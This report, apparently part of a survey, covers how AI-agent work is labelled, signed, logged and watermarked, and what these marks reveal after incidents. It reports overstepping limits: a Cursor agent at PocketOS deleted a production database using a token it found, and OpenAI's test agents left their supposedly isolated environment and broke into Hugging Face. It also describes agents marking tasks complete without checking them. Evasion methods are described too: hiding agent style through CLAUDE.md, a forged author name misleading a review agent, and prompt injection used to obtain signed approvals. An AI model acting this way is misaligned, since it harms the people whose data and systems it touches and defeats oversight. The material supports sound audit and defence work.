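The number of labels missing from the kernel is hard to measure because nobody knows which unlabelled patches involved AI. A project can avoid that uncertainty by describing how it produced its code as a whole. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn a proof of about a hundred pages into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They state that agents generated all 126,367 lines of the Lean library, so a reader knows that a machine wrote any given line, even without a label. But work could pass between different models and harnesses, and a reader can't tell from this statement which of them wrote a particular line.

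Without such a statement, a missing label can lead to a dispute that nobody can settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits had no sign of an agent, and the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment.

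Researchers sometimes overlook existing labels. Ghaleb examined 6,618 pull requests that AIDev, a widely used collection, lists as human. In 334 of them (5.0 percent), he found explicit evidence of AI use, such as an agent's trailer or a link to a session. AIDev had classified pull requests by the account that submitted them.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects that need to know about agent use require disclosure and run an automated check for the trailer. The check can confirm only that the trailer is present. It would work better if commits made without AI also had to be labeled "no AI", because it would then block any commit with a forgotten label. Today, an agent's commit with a forgotten label looks the same as human work.

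### How squashing and rebasing lose labels

Labels can also disappear after the agent has added them. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new one whose message the person merging can edit. If the agent's trailer was in one of the original commits and the maintainer writes a new summary without it, the main branch has no trailer. The original commits may remain visible on the pull-request page, but an auditor who scans only the main branch's history won't see them.

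Squashing can also make a label too broad. Suppose an agent writes 40 lines in one commit and a developer writes 400 in seven others. If the squashed commit keeps the trailer, the label applies to all 440 lines.

Rebasing moves a series of commits onto a newer version of the project. Git normally keeps their messages, but developers often tidy up the commits in the same step. The "fixup" option merges a commit into the one before it and discards its message, along with any trailer. The "squash" option joins the messages, so a trailer from the first may land in the middle of the combined text, where Git no longer parses it as a trailer.

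The evidence of Copilot's work that survives squashing can vary within months. Copilot usually starts a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", and some squashed messages keep that line. Horikawa and colleagues found it in 26.3 percent of Copilot's messages in February 2026 and 8.8 percent in April, before the share recovered. All of these commits came from Copilot's own account, so the change was in the messages rather than in who wrote the code. The researchers advise toolmakers to record the agent in a form that survives squashing, such as signed commit metadata.

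### Guessing the agent when the label is gone

Ghaleb's AgenTag tries to recover a missing label from the style of a pull request. He trained it on 33,580 pull requests by five agents from AIDev, plus the 6,618 listed as human. It works in these steps:

1. It deletes trailers, links to the tools' websites, standard templates and the tools' own names.
2. It converts the title, description and commit messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style, and adds 41 measurements such as the length of the description and the number of files changed.
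3. A small neural network learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together.
4. AgenTag assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest. If none is near enough, it reports an unknown agent.

Researchers have to remove the labels from commit messages before measuring anything. In the original text, 55 percent of Copilot's commit messages had more than one line, but only 2 percent did after Ghaleb removed the labels. A classifier trained on the originals would have mistaken the lines added by labels for part of Copilot's writing style.

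AgenTag reached an overall F1 score of 96 percent using all the information from step 2. The next table gives results for a text-only version, which Ghaleb ran with and without the labels.

| Agent | F1 without labels | F1 with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 98% | 99% |
| Copilot | 97% | 99% |
| Devin | 88% | 95% |
| Cursor | 74% | 83% |
| Claude Code | 45% | 72% |

Codex is easy to recognise because it writes very little, and Copilot because it writes long descriptions. Claude Code is much harder to recognise without its trailer. It is also the rarest agent in the data, with 458 pull requests, which AIDev had found by their trailer. When the trailer is present, a plain text search works better than the classifier, because the trailer appears in all of Claude Code's pull requests and in only 0.2 percent of the other agents'.

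New agents are harder to identify, because tools appear faster than anyone can collect examples. Ghaleb left one agent at a time out of the training data and tested whether AgenTag could flag its pull requests as unfamiliar. Given one pull request from the omitted agent and one from a known agent, AgenTag ranked the omitted agent's as less familiar about 84 percent of the time. Ten labelled examples were enough to add the new agent without retraining, but the average F1 across all five agents was then 67 percent, compared with about 85 percent when all five were in the training data.

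Horikawa and colleagues had worse results with single commits. When their training data contained no Claude Code commits, a vocabulary-based detector ranked that agent's commits above human ones only 52 times in 100. Their main detector, with its threshold set on the other agents, found 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits.

AgenTag separated agents from people with an F1 score of 89 percent on a test set with equal numbers of each, but few repositories are so evenly divided. If it misclassified 11 percent of each group, and agents wrote 59 of 1,000 pull requests, it would flag about 53 pull requests from agents and 104 from people. About two-thirds of its flags would then be wrong, much the same as for the best detector for single commits.

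Ghaleb expects style to outlast labels because changing it takes more than deleting a line. But he also points out that a developer can easily get around AgenTag by using a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads before it starts work, to tell the agent to keep descriptions plain and human-like.

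## What do signatures and attestations add to a label?

Unlike an ordinary commit label, a signed statement shows who made it and whether anyone has changed it since, though the statement can still be false. Software companies have long used signatures to protect the path from source code to finished program, and several newer formats apply them to the work of AI agents. A signature's value to an investigator depends mostly on who can use the signing key and where the signed information came from.

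### What a commit signature covers

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short code calculated from the commit's contents. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) lists those contents as the project's files, the immediately preceding commits, the author's and committer's names, the timestamps and the message. A developer who signs a commit signs the same information, so the signature covers a co-author line in the message as well as the code. Deleting that line or changing the code later breaks the signature.

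Many projects keep a lockfile, which lists the hashes of the outside packages they use. *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) points out that these hashes show whether a package has changed since the project recorded it, but not whether it was the right package to begin with. An unsigned author name is even weaker evidence, because Git accepts any name. *Co-authored-by is a lie* describes how researchers misled a Claude-based reviewer in April 2026 by putting a trusted developer's name on a commit.

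To check a signature, a verifier has to know whose key made it. GitHub and GitLab each keep their own list of users' keys, and GitHub shows a "Verified" badge when a signature matches a key on its list. Squashing and rebasing create new commits, so the original signatures don't carry over. When a maintainer squashes a pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the new commit with its own key, so the badge confirms GitHub's signature rather than the developer's or the agent's.

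In June 2025, Copilot's coding agent did not sign its commits, and *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) advised teams to relax their signing rules to use it. More recently, Tenki, a company that sells automated code review, has described agent commits that do have the badge. It recommends treating an agent's signature as an audit trail and still reviewing the code. Tenki profits from that advice, but it is right that a signature doesn't show whether the code works.

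### Sigstore's short-lived keys

A private key that a developer keeps for years may be lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by using a new key for each signature:

1. The signing tool creates a pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and receives a token that identifies the account. An automated job gets its token from the platform it runs on.
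3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the commit or file, and Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no deletions, records the signature. The tool then discards the private key.

A verifier can still check years later that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid. An attacker who breaks into the developer's laptop the day after signing will not find the signing key there.

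Morrison considers the cryptography sound but objects that the signer's identity belongs to the login provider, so a developer who changes provider becomes a different signer. For agents, it matters more whose login they use. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use the developer's login, and the certificate then names the developer. An agent that runs as a job on a hosted platform can get a certificate that names the job, which distinguishes its work from the developer's. Sigstore has no category for AI agents and treats both as ordinary identities.

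### What an in-toto attestation contains

A commit signature can't cover information that isn't in the commit, such as who approved it afterwards. in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software, keeps such information in a separate document. in-toto divides an attestation into four layers:

- The **predicate** contains the claims, for example which tests a program passed.
- The **statement** ties those claims to a subject and names the type of claim.
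- The **envelope** holds the encoded statement and one or more signatures.
- The **bundle** groups several attestations together.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement's subject as a list of software artifacts, each with its hash. The signature covers the whole statement and a field that identifies its format, so nobody can attach the claims to a different commit without invalidating the signature. The intended reader is a program that enforces a policy, such as one that refuses to deploy anything without a passing test.

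in-toto has no special field for AI agents. It doesn't need one, because anybody can define a new type of claim. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines one for AI-written commits. It records the model, the instructions that governed the agent and whether a person approved the result, and it classifies the author as human, AI-assisted or autonomous AI. Patchwork, a small auditing tool, has its own type for agent sessions. A verifier written for one of these types can't interpret the other, so an auditor with several agent tools may need several verifiers.

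### SLSA's build and source levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for grading how well a project protects its software. SLSA 1.2 has two tracks, *Build* and *Source*, and the table combines their requirements.

| Level | Main requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
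| Build 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | Version control | Confusion over which version someone used |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when | Rewritten history |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's rules | Changes that bypass those rules |
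| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | One person acting alone |

The build track would not have prevented the failed checkout. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides for practitioners, lists malicious but properly built source code among the problems that build records alone don't solve. An honest mistake gets through in the same way. At Build Level 3, the platform would have packaged the limit of 20 connections and signed an accurate record of the build.

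The source track is more relevant, although none of its roles is an AI agent. SLSA distinguishes trusted from untrusted people and allows for a "trusted robot", which is automation that the organisation has authorised for defined tasks. Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside packages, is one example. No single person must be able to change the robot's identity or code. A coding agent might meet this definition, but a prompt injection can change what the agent does without changing its code, and the definition doesn't cover that case.

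Source Level 4 requires both parties to a review to be people, so the review agent's approval of the shop's change would not have counted. Someone other than the developer would have had to look at the 20. But an organisation may grant a trusted robot a permanent exception, and a shop that relies on a review agent might well do so. The platform would also have counted the developer as one of the two people even if he had never seen the change, because the agent used his account.

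Fahad and colleagues argue that every commit, whether a person or an AI wrote it, must be signed and tied to a verified identity, and they cite SLSA as a formal version of this principle. SLSA's source track is less strict. It requires the hosting platform to have a way to identify its users, and signatures are one option alongside ordinary logins. SLSA also lets each platform choose the format of its source records, and organisations can add their own properties under names that begin with ORG_SOURCE_. A company could use such a property to certify that every agent commit has a stored run record.

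In *Proposal*, GitHub user razashariff suggested separate SLSA levels for agents. These levels would certify that an agent's own code, tools and model are genuine, but not what the agent later writes. SLSA version 1.2 does not include them.

Customer demand has helped spread the SLSA build levels. According to *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, buyers often ask for Level 3 in a tender, accept Level 2 at first, and bring up the gap again at renewal.

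### Formats made for agents

SLSA and in-toto work with whole commits or packages, but one commit often mixes lines from a person with lines from an agent. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a format for recording which lines came from which conversation. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* describes a Git extension with a similar purpose. Morrison's proposal distinguishes between the people, bots and models behind each commit, but doesn't track individual lines.

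| Format | What it records | Where | Signed? | Status or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Lines, model, conversation | Each tool decides | No signature field | Draft for comment, version 0.1.0 |
| Git AI | Lines, agent, model, session | Git notes | No signature described | Hundreds of teams, by its own account |
| Morrison's trailers | Person, bot, model | Commit message | Optionally, by the person or organisation | Individual proposal with no formal standing |
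| Patchwork | Agent session | Local file and Git note | Yes | Off by default in version 0.6.9 |

An example record in Agent Trace attributes lines 42 to 67 of a file to Claude Opus 4.5 and links to the conversation that produced them. To trace a line, an investigator uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks in that commit's record for the range that contains the line. If an automatic formatter has since changed the line, Git returns the formatter's commit, so the investigator looks for the record under the wrong commit.

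The format allows a hash of the lines, which can help find code that has moved. Cursor's example uses murmur3, a fast hash that does not protect against forgery.

Agent Trace requires so little information that a valid record may identify only lines 1 to 50 of a file as written by AI, with no model, commit or conversation. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to each tool. The format is also unfinished, since its schema rejects the version number "0.1.0" used in its own examples. The link to the conversation would be the most useful feature for the shop's engineer, provided that the vendor had kept the conversation and gave her access to it.

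Git AI is a Git extension that keeps its record of agent-written lines through the rebases and squashes that remove ordinary labels. Each time an agent edits a file, the agent runs a command that reports the lines it wrote. When someone commits, Git AI saves the report in a Git note, which attaches to the commit without changing its hash. If a developer later rebases or squashes the work, Git AI moves and merges the notes to match. The free version needs no account. The paid version stores prompts and can connect an incident to the agent session behind it.

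Git AI calls its attribution accurate because it relies on the agents' reports, not on guesses from style. But no agent reports the code that a developer pastes in from a chat window. An ordinary copy of a repository also leaves out the Git notes that store the attribution, unless someone configures Git to fetch them. Anyone with permission to write to the repository can alter a note without changing the commit.

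Morrison's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The version of August 2026 defines three trailers:

- `Acted-By` names a person or organisation, who has a private key and can sign.
- `Executed-By` names a bot, which has a key with limited authority.
- `Drafted-With` names an AI model, which has no key and can't sign anything.

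A verifier must reject a commit that lists a model under `Acted-By`. The verifier looks up the signer's public key in the domain name system (DNS), so the scheme doesn't depend on GitHub or any other host.

The signature covers only the tree hash, a value computed from all the project's files, and not the commit message or history. Morrison chose this so that signatures would survive rebases and squashes, but they often won't. If a colleague has changed any other file in the meantime, the rebased commit has a different tree hash and the signature no longer matches.

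The choice also weakens the labels. The trailers are part of the commit message, which the signature doesn't cover, so someone can replace one model's name with another and the signature still passes. An ordinary Git signature on the same commit would prevent this, and the proposal allows both. In May, Morrison described the person's signature as the protection against false model labels. The August version withdraws that claim and warns that a signature does not attest to which tools were used.

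### An attestation for the failed checkout

Suppose the shop had run its coding agent on a server of its own, under a separate account, and had required a person's approval for configuration changes. The server commits the agent's work directly and signs an in-toto attestation once the change has been merged. Without the JSON punctuation, it might read:

```
Statement type:  in-toto Statement, version 1
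Subject:         commit 7c1e09b4..., repository shop-config
Claim type:      shop/agent-commit, version 1
Claims
  Agent:         config-agent
  Model:         Claude Fable 5.2
  Instructions:  SHA-256 hash 51d0a6f2...
  Approved by:   j.lind
Signature:       shop agent server
```

The attestation can't be part of the commit it describes, because adding it would change the commit's hash. The shop could keep it in a Git note, as Patchwork does, or in a database. Before deployment, a verifier makes these checks:

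| Check | Forgery it stops |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the agent server's public key | An outsider invents an attestation or edits a real one |
| The shop accepts this signer for this type of claim | A developer signs false claims with his own valid key |
| The commit hash matches the commit about to be deployed | Someone reuses the attestation of a harmless commit |
| The claim type is the expected one | Someone passes off a signed test result as an approval |
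| The stored instructions give the same hash | Someone rewrites the instructions after the failure |
| J. Lind is an authorised person, and the repository shows the approval | The server names someone who never approved the change |

It is easy to forget to check who signed. A valid signature can come from the wrong party, so SLSA requires anyone who certifies a source level to know which issuer is responsible for each type of attestation.

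None of these checks confirms the model's version, because the server can verify only which model it requested, not which one the vendor ran. A forger can avoid all six checks by submitting a commit with no attestation, unless the pipeline refuses such commits. If it does, people's commits need attestations too, which is presumably why *Predicate Specification* includes "human" among its types of author.

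The change from 200 to 20 would have passed every check, but when the engineer had to explain it that night, she would have known which agent made the commit, which model the server had requested and whom to ask about the approval. Because the server commits the agent's output directly, a later edit by the developer would have appeared as a separate commit. She could not have recovered the instructions from the hash, but if the shop had kept them in a run record, she could have used the hash to confirm that they were the original ones and then searched them for the number 20.

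### What a valid signature leaves open

Morrison points out that a valid signature on a commit proves only that the holder of a particular key asserted its content at the time of signing. It does not prove that the key holder wrote or read the content, or that a bot had permission to act for them. In his view, a signature helps establish who is answerable for a commit, but not what happened when someone made it.

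The gap is widest when an agent can use a developer's key. Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically. If the developer in the failed checkout had done so, the agent's commit would have had a "Verified" badge under his name. That would have been worse for the engineer than no signature, because it would have given her more reason to believe that he had typed the 20 himself.

Morrison recommends moving the key out of the developer's ordinary programs and into a separate signing service or a hardware device. A device that requires a touch for each signature would stop an agent from signing unnoticed, but it would help less if the developer approves forty commits a day and no longer looks at them. Giving the agent its own account and key is a better solution, as long as the agent can't access the developer's.

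Records written by a platform have a similar weakness. SLSA describes source provenance as a statement of fact "from the perspective of" the hosting platform, so a verifier who accepts the record is also trusting that it is accurate and that the platform has not falsified it. Build Level 3 reduces this risk by keeping the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps. This separation matters even more with an agent, which chooses its own commands. If the agent can reach the key, an attacker could use prompt injection to get signed approvals for any change.

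This separation is harder to achieve with tools that run on the developer's computer. Patchwork and agentdiff both work through hooks there, and agentdiff signs a line-by-line record as the agent writes the code. Such a signature can reveal later changes to the record, but it offers less protection against a person or an agent who controls the computer at the time of signing.

A signature can also protect a claim that nobody checked. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* gives a script that takes the agent's name from a setting on the developer's computer and writes it into an Assisted-by trailer. It then explains how to carry the disclosure into the build record. If the setting is wrong, the build platform signs the wrong name. The most direct remedy for the model's version would be for the model's vendor to sign each response, since only the vendor knows which model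 produced it.

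## How can logs, agent runs and messages between agents be marked?

An attestation can hold a hash of an agent's instructions, but the hash is useful only if someone also kept the instructions in a run record that nobody could change without detection. This record grows with every tool call, so software has to protect it entry by entry. Messages between agents are harder to protect because their text often gets separated from the log it came from.

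### A hash-chained log

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the new entry, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing. A log of the failed checkout might look like this, with invented and much shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
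|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request: make connection settings consistent | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Edit: connection limit changed from 200 to 20 | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Tests passed | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose someone later changes the new limit in entry 2 to 180. The hash of the changed entry is 19d6, which doesn't match the stored 7c02. If the person replaces the stored hash too, entry 3 fails the check, because hashing 19d6 with "Tests passed" doesn't produce its stored hash, e95b.

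Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate entry 3 too, which makes the log consistent again and leaves no sign of the change. Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the file makes the change detectable. If the pipeline had put e95b in the commit's attestation, or sent it to a server that the developer couldn't alter, the rebuilt log would end in a different hash from the copy. The copy would also reveal if someone had deleted the last few entries, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

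An outside copy of the hash protects only the entries that existed when the pipeline made the copy, and a mismatch doesn't show which entry changed. Copying the hash every few minutes reduces both problems. No hash can reveal an entry that was false from the start or an action that the harness never logged.

### What 45 real sessions could establish

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, tried such a log on one developer's real work. They converted the transcripts of 45 sessions in which the first author had used Copilot's agent mode between April and October 2026 into a hash-chained log of 42,398 events. The sessions included 20,577 tool executions. The log was a fifth of the transcripts' size, and a laptop could check the whole chain in about a third of a second.

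When they altered one event in the middle, the check found it. That kind of tampering is easier to detect, because someone who also rebuilt the later hashes would have passed the check unless there was an outside copy. The chain also began only when they converted the transcripts, so the check can't detect changes made before then.

The records answered some questions about the agent's work, within limits:

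| Question | What the records showed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Did each edit take effect? | 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded | A log written at the time of the request would list them as done |
| Did the agent check its code after the last edit? | Not in about 23% of the exchanges where it edited code | The log shows that a check ran, not whether it passed |
| Did it check a task before marking it complete? | Not in 186 of 322 cases | A person may have tested the code by hand |
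| Did one session build on another's files? | Yes, in 24 pairs of sessions | The match is by file path, so an overwritten file could create a false link |

The 23 percent depends heavily on how the researchers read the log. Their first rules gave 42 percent because they missed informal checks, such as importing the edited module to see whether it loads. The final rules gave 25 percent, and correcting for errors found in a hand-checked sample lowered this to 23, with a plausible range of 17 to 36. Formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of the checks. More often, the agent ran the changed program or opened the page in a browser. An auditor who searched the log only for test runs would conclude that the agent had checked far less than it had.

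The records also show why short retention is risky. When one session read a file another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions only if one began within ten minutes of the other's end found 6 of the 24 pairs. The records all come from one developer and one product, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

The log omits prompts, commands and file contents to keep secrets out. In the failed checkout, the engineer could have learned from it that an edit to a particular file succeeded and whether a check followed. She would have needed the original transcript to learn that the new limit was 20 or what the developer had asked for. A log can store a hash of each omitted text so that anyone who has the transcript can confirm that it is genuine.

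### Signing messages between agents

A sender's name in a message is only text unless something authenticates it, like the author's name on a commit. The message format that Google Cloud documents has open metadata fields that could hold a signature.

Suppose the shop's coding agent reports to the review agent that the tests have passed, and the harness signs the message with the coding agent's private key. Signing the words alone isn't enough, because "tests passed" could apply to any change. The signature should cover these fields as well:

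| Signed field | What can happen if the signature doesn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Someone forwards the message to an agent it was not meant for |
| Task | Someone reuses an old "tests passed" for a new change |
| Message identifier and time | Someone submits the same message twice |
| Hash of the message it answers | Someone attaches a "yes" to a different question |

The recipient also has to reject identifiers it has already seen. For a later audit, the log must keep the signed message unchanged, including whitespace.

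If all the agents share the harness's key, a valid signature shows only which harness sent the message. Separate keys can identify the agent, as long as no agent can use another's. Even then, a signature on a message saying that the tests passed doesn't show that they did. If a prompt injection has taken over the coding agent, the harness will sign the attacker's text with a valid key.

Signatures are also lost when agents rework each other's text. If a lead agent merges three helpers' reports into one document, none of the helpers' signatures matches the result.

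### Recovering each agent's part from the final text

For such documents, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose Implicit Execution Tracing, a statistical watermark with a different key for each agent. Before each token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. It then slightly raises the scores of tokens in some parts of that order and lowers them in others, following a pattern that belongs to the agent. An auditor who has a register of all the keys can later divide up the finished text:

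1. The detector moves a window of 64 tokens along the text, 16 tokens at a time.
2. In each window, it calculates how well the tokens fit each agent's pattern.
3. It subtracts the second-best agent's score from the best one's and looks for places where this lead changes sharply.
4. It cuts the text at those places and assigns each piece to the agent whose pattern fits best.

Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations among four, five or six agents, all running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The detector assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Older watermarks with a separate key for each agent reached 74 to 84 percent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, given only the text, got at most about a third right.

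Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced detection by about 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the pieces with unmarked text. In these two tests the detector was given the start and end of each agent's part, so the loss in a real audit could be larger.

Knowing which agent wrote each part isn't enough to tell which one made the mistake. In another test, a language model read transcripts of failed tasks and had to name the agent responsible. It was right 33 to 54 percent of the time when the transcript included the agents' names, but at most 4 percent of the time when every agent was called "Agent". Using names recovered from the watermark raised this to between 22 and 24 percent.

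Like other statistical watermarks, this one would be weak in code. It could also introduce bugs because it changes the model's probabilities. Nian and colleagues found no significant loss on arithmetic and school mathematics, but they tested only 100 problems of each kind, so they could have missed a drop of several points. The agents must also cooperate, and the researchers did not test forged marks.

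If the lead agent summarises the helpers' reports in its own words, every token carries the lead agent's mark, so the marks can't be used to trace a mistaken fact to the helper that supplied it.

### A mark in the agent's choices

A behavioural watermark is a pattern hidden in which actions an agent chooses, so it can survive in a log that records only the actions. *AgentMark* hides an identifying number this way without changing how often the agent takes each action. It first asks the model to list its possible next actions with a probability for each. Suppose a coding agent gives these:

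- run the tests, 50 percent
- edit the file, 30 percent
- search the code, 20 percent

The software divides these probabilities into groups in which every action is equally likely:

| Group | Actions in the group | Chance of using the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run tests | 20% |
| B | Run tests, edit | 20% |
| C | Run tests, edit, search | 60% |

The overall chance of each action is unchanged. The agent runs the tests in all of group A's 20 percent, half of group B's 20 percent and a third of group C's 60 percent, for a total of 50 percent. It edits 30 percent of the time, with 10 from B and 20 from C, and searches 20 percent of the time, all from C.

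A secret key, combined with the log up to this step, determines which group to use. Suppose it is group B. The key also determines which of the group's two actions stands for 0 and which for 1, and the agent takes the action that matches the next bit of the identifying number. If running the tests stands for 0 and the next bit is 1, the agent edits the file. An auditor with the key, the log and the listed probabilities repeats the calculation, finds that this step used group B, and reads the edit as a 1.

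Group A holds no bits, B holds one, and C holds one or two, so this step carries 1.1 bits on average. If the agent had had a 98 percent chance of running the tests and a 1 percent chance of choosing each alternative, the average would have been 0.045 bits. In the experiments, agents' steps carried about 1.2 bits each in ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and 0.49 in ToolBench, which uses real software tools.

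Logs often lack some steps, so *AgentMark* mixes the number's bits so that the detector can recover the number from any large enough set of surviving steps. Eight bits beyond the number's length are enough to keep false matches below 1 percent. But the surviving steps must be exact. When the researchers reworded the logged observations without changing their meaning, the detector recovered only 17 percent of the bits.

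These figures make it doubtful that the mark could identify a single agent run. Giving each of a million runs its own number takes 20 bits, or 28 with the extra eight. The median coding session that Zhu and colleagues recorded had 25 tool calls, which would carry about 12 bits at the rate for software tools and 30 at the household rate. A detector can combine evidence from many logs to recover a vendor's number, which stays the same in every run, but it can't do this for a number that changes with each run. Decoding the mark also requires the exact log, and if the harness had recorded the run's number there, an auditor could simply read it.

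### Watermarks that prove ownership

Several behavioural watermarks exist mainly to prove who owns an agent. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that passes off another company's agent as its own and edits the logs to hide this. Its watermark puts one mark in the agent's choice of actions and another in the number of log records after each decision. Much of the first mark survives if the reseller deletes records, and rewording them doesn't affect the second. The second mark adds 11 or 12 log entries per household task that repeat what the agent already knows. An auditor who doesn't know about these entries could mistake them for real observations.

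*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar kind of theft. The marked agent behaves normally until its owner sends a request containing a secret code, and then its actions spell out an ownership message. Because ordinary runs don't contain the mark, it can't make them worse, but an investigator also wouldn't find it in the log of the run that caused an incident.

*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for coding agents that comes closest to an audit tool. It hides an owner's number in small choices about how the agent looks at files. It also inserts extra read-only actions as seals. The type of each seal depends on a secret key and the actions since the last seal. If someone later changes a protected action, the next seal usually no longer matches, which shows roughly where the edit was.

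The next table gives each watermark's effect on success and one or two measures of recovery. The studies used different models and tasks, so their success rates aren't comparable.

| Watermark | Success without the mark | Success with the mark | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentMark* | 89.5% household, 59.9% software tools | 89.3%, 59.7% | 1.2 and 0.49 bits per step |
| TRACE | 82.4% household, 77.2% software tools | 83.6%, 76.6% | From one household run, each mark found 85–94% of the time, with 1% false positives |
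| TrajMark | 26.3% coding | 26.9% | Owner's number correct in all 27 batches; 95.5–100% of single edits detected |
| LoRo-Mark | 60–71% across data, business and social tasks | Identical | Message recovered 88% of the time after someone replaced a tenth of the actions |

Zou and colleagues measured pass rates of 50 to 59 percent with *AgentMark* and 60 to 71 percent without it, but Gao and colleagues saw no loss. One possible reason for the loss is that *AgentMark* preserves the probabilities the model outputs when asked how likely it is to choose each action, which may differ from how it would actually choose. Zou and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion parameters, which may be too small to estimate its own behaviour well.

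For an audit, the most useful idea in TrajMark is the seal that shows where somebody edited a log. But its seals cover much less than a hash chain does. They protect the type and order of important actions and the names of the files involved, but not the full commands or what the agent wrote. Someone could change the logged limit from 20 to 180 and every seal would still match. Because there are only twelve types of seal, a changed section also passes its own seal by chance about one time in twelve, although a further seal over each pair of sections catches most of these changes. Zeng and colleagues prefer hash chains and signatures wherever a trusted logger can attach them.

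### A hidden mark or a signed field?

An organisation that runs all the agents should normally use signed fields and a hash-chained log. Its harness already has each agent's identity and task, so it can record them exactly, even for a one-word message. Recovering the same information from a hidden mark would require a statistical test, with a real chance of error. But a hidden mark stays in text that someone has copied without the fields, so a company whose agents' prose often ends up in emails and support tickets might want one as a fallback.

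Signed fields also suit several organisations that work together openly, because each can check the others' signatures but can't forge them. Hidden marks are worse at settling disputes. Zeng and colleagues point out that anyone with the key to their marking scheme can produce a valid mark for any owner. If two companies share the key, either could have forged the evidence, and if only one has it, the other must take its word for the result.

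A hidden mark is more clearly useful when a reseller controls the log and wants to hide where the work came from. Gao and colleagues note that a reseller can remove the original provider's signature. Customers could insist on signed logs, but a reseller that claims the agent as its own can sign them itself, and customers would have no reason to ask for another signature. The provider could still look for its mark in the agent's choices if it can get the log.

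## Do marks help investigators after an incident?

Investigators of three incidents in 2026 worked mainly from logs, timestamps and login credentials. A mark in the text would have made little difference at PocketOS, where the founder knew at once which agent had deleted his database. It might have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but for days couldn't tell whose it was.

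### PocketOS and the agent's confession

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that stored them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a 30-hour timeline of the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

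Crane already knew that an AI agent had deleted the database, which model it ran on and which session to look at. The agent's authority to delete it still needed explaining. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent detected a credential mismatch and deleted the storage volume to fix it, using an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token, created for managing web domains, also allowed this.

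No mark in the text would have explained that. A call to delete a volume consists of a command and an identifier, so it has no room for a watermark. A label on the call could have identified the caller to Railway as an agent, but the token would still have been valid. The session log can show where the agent found the token and what it had read before using it.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and describes the answer as a written confession. The Verge advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. A model asked to explain an earlier choice may still have the earlier steps in its input, but its explanation is a new text, not a record of what led to the choice. A watermark could prove that Claude wrote the confession, which nobody disputes. To find out whether the confession is true, an investigator has to compare it with the log line by line.

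### How two companies found they had the same case

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had rebuilt the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, using its own AI agents to do most of the reading, but it still did not know which model the intruder used.

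The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment that it believed was isolated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company didn't know what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies' investigations connected on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

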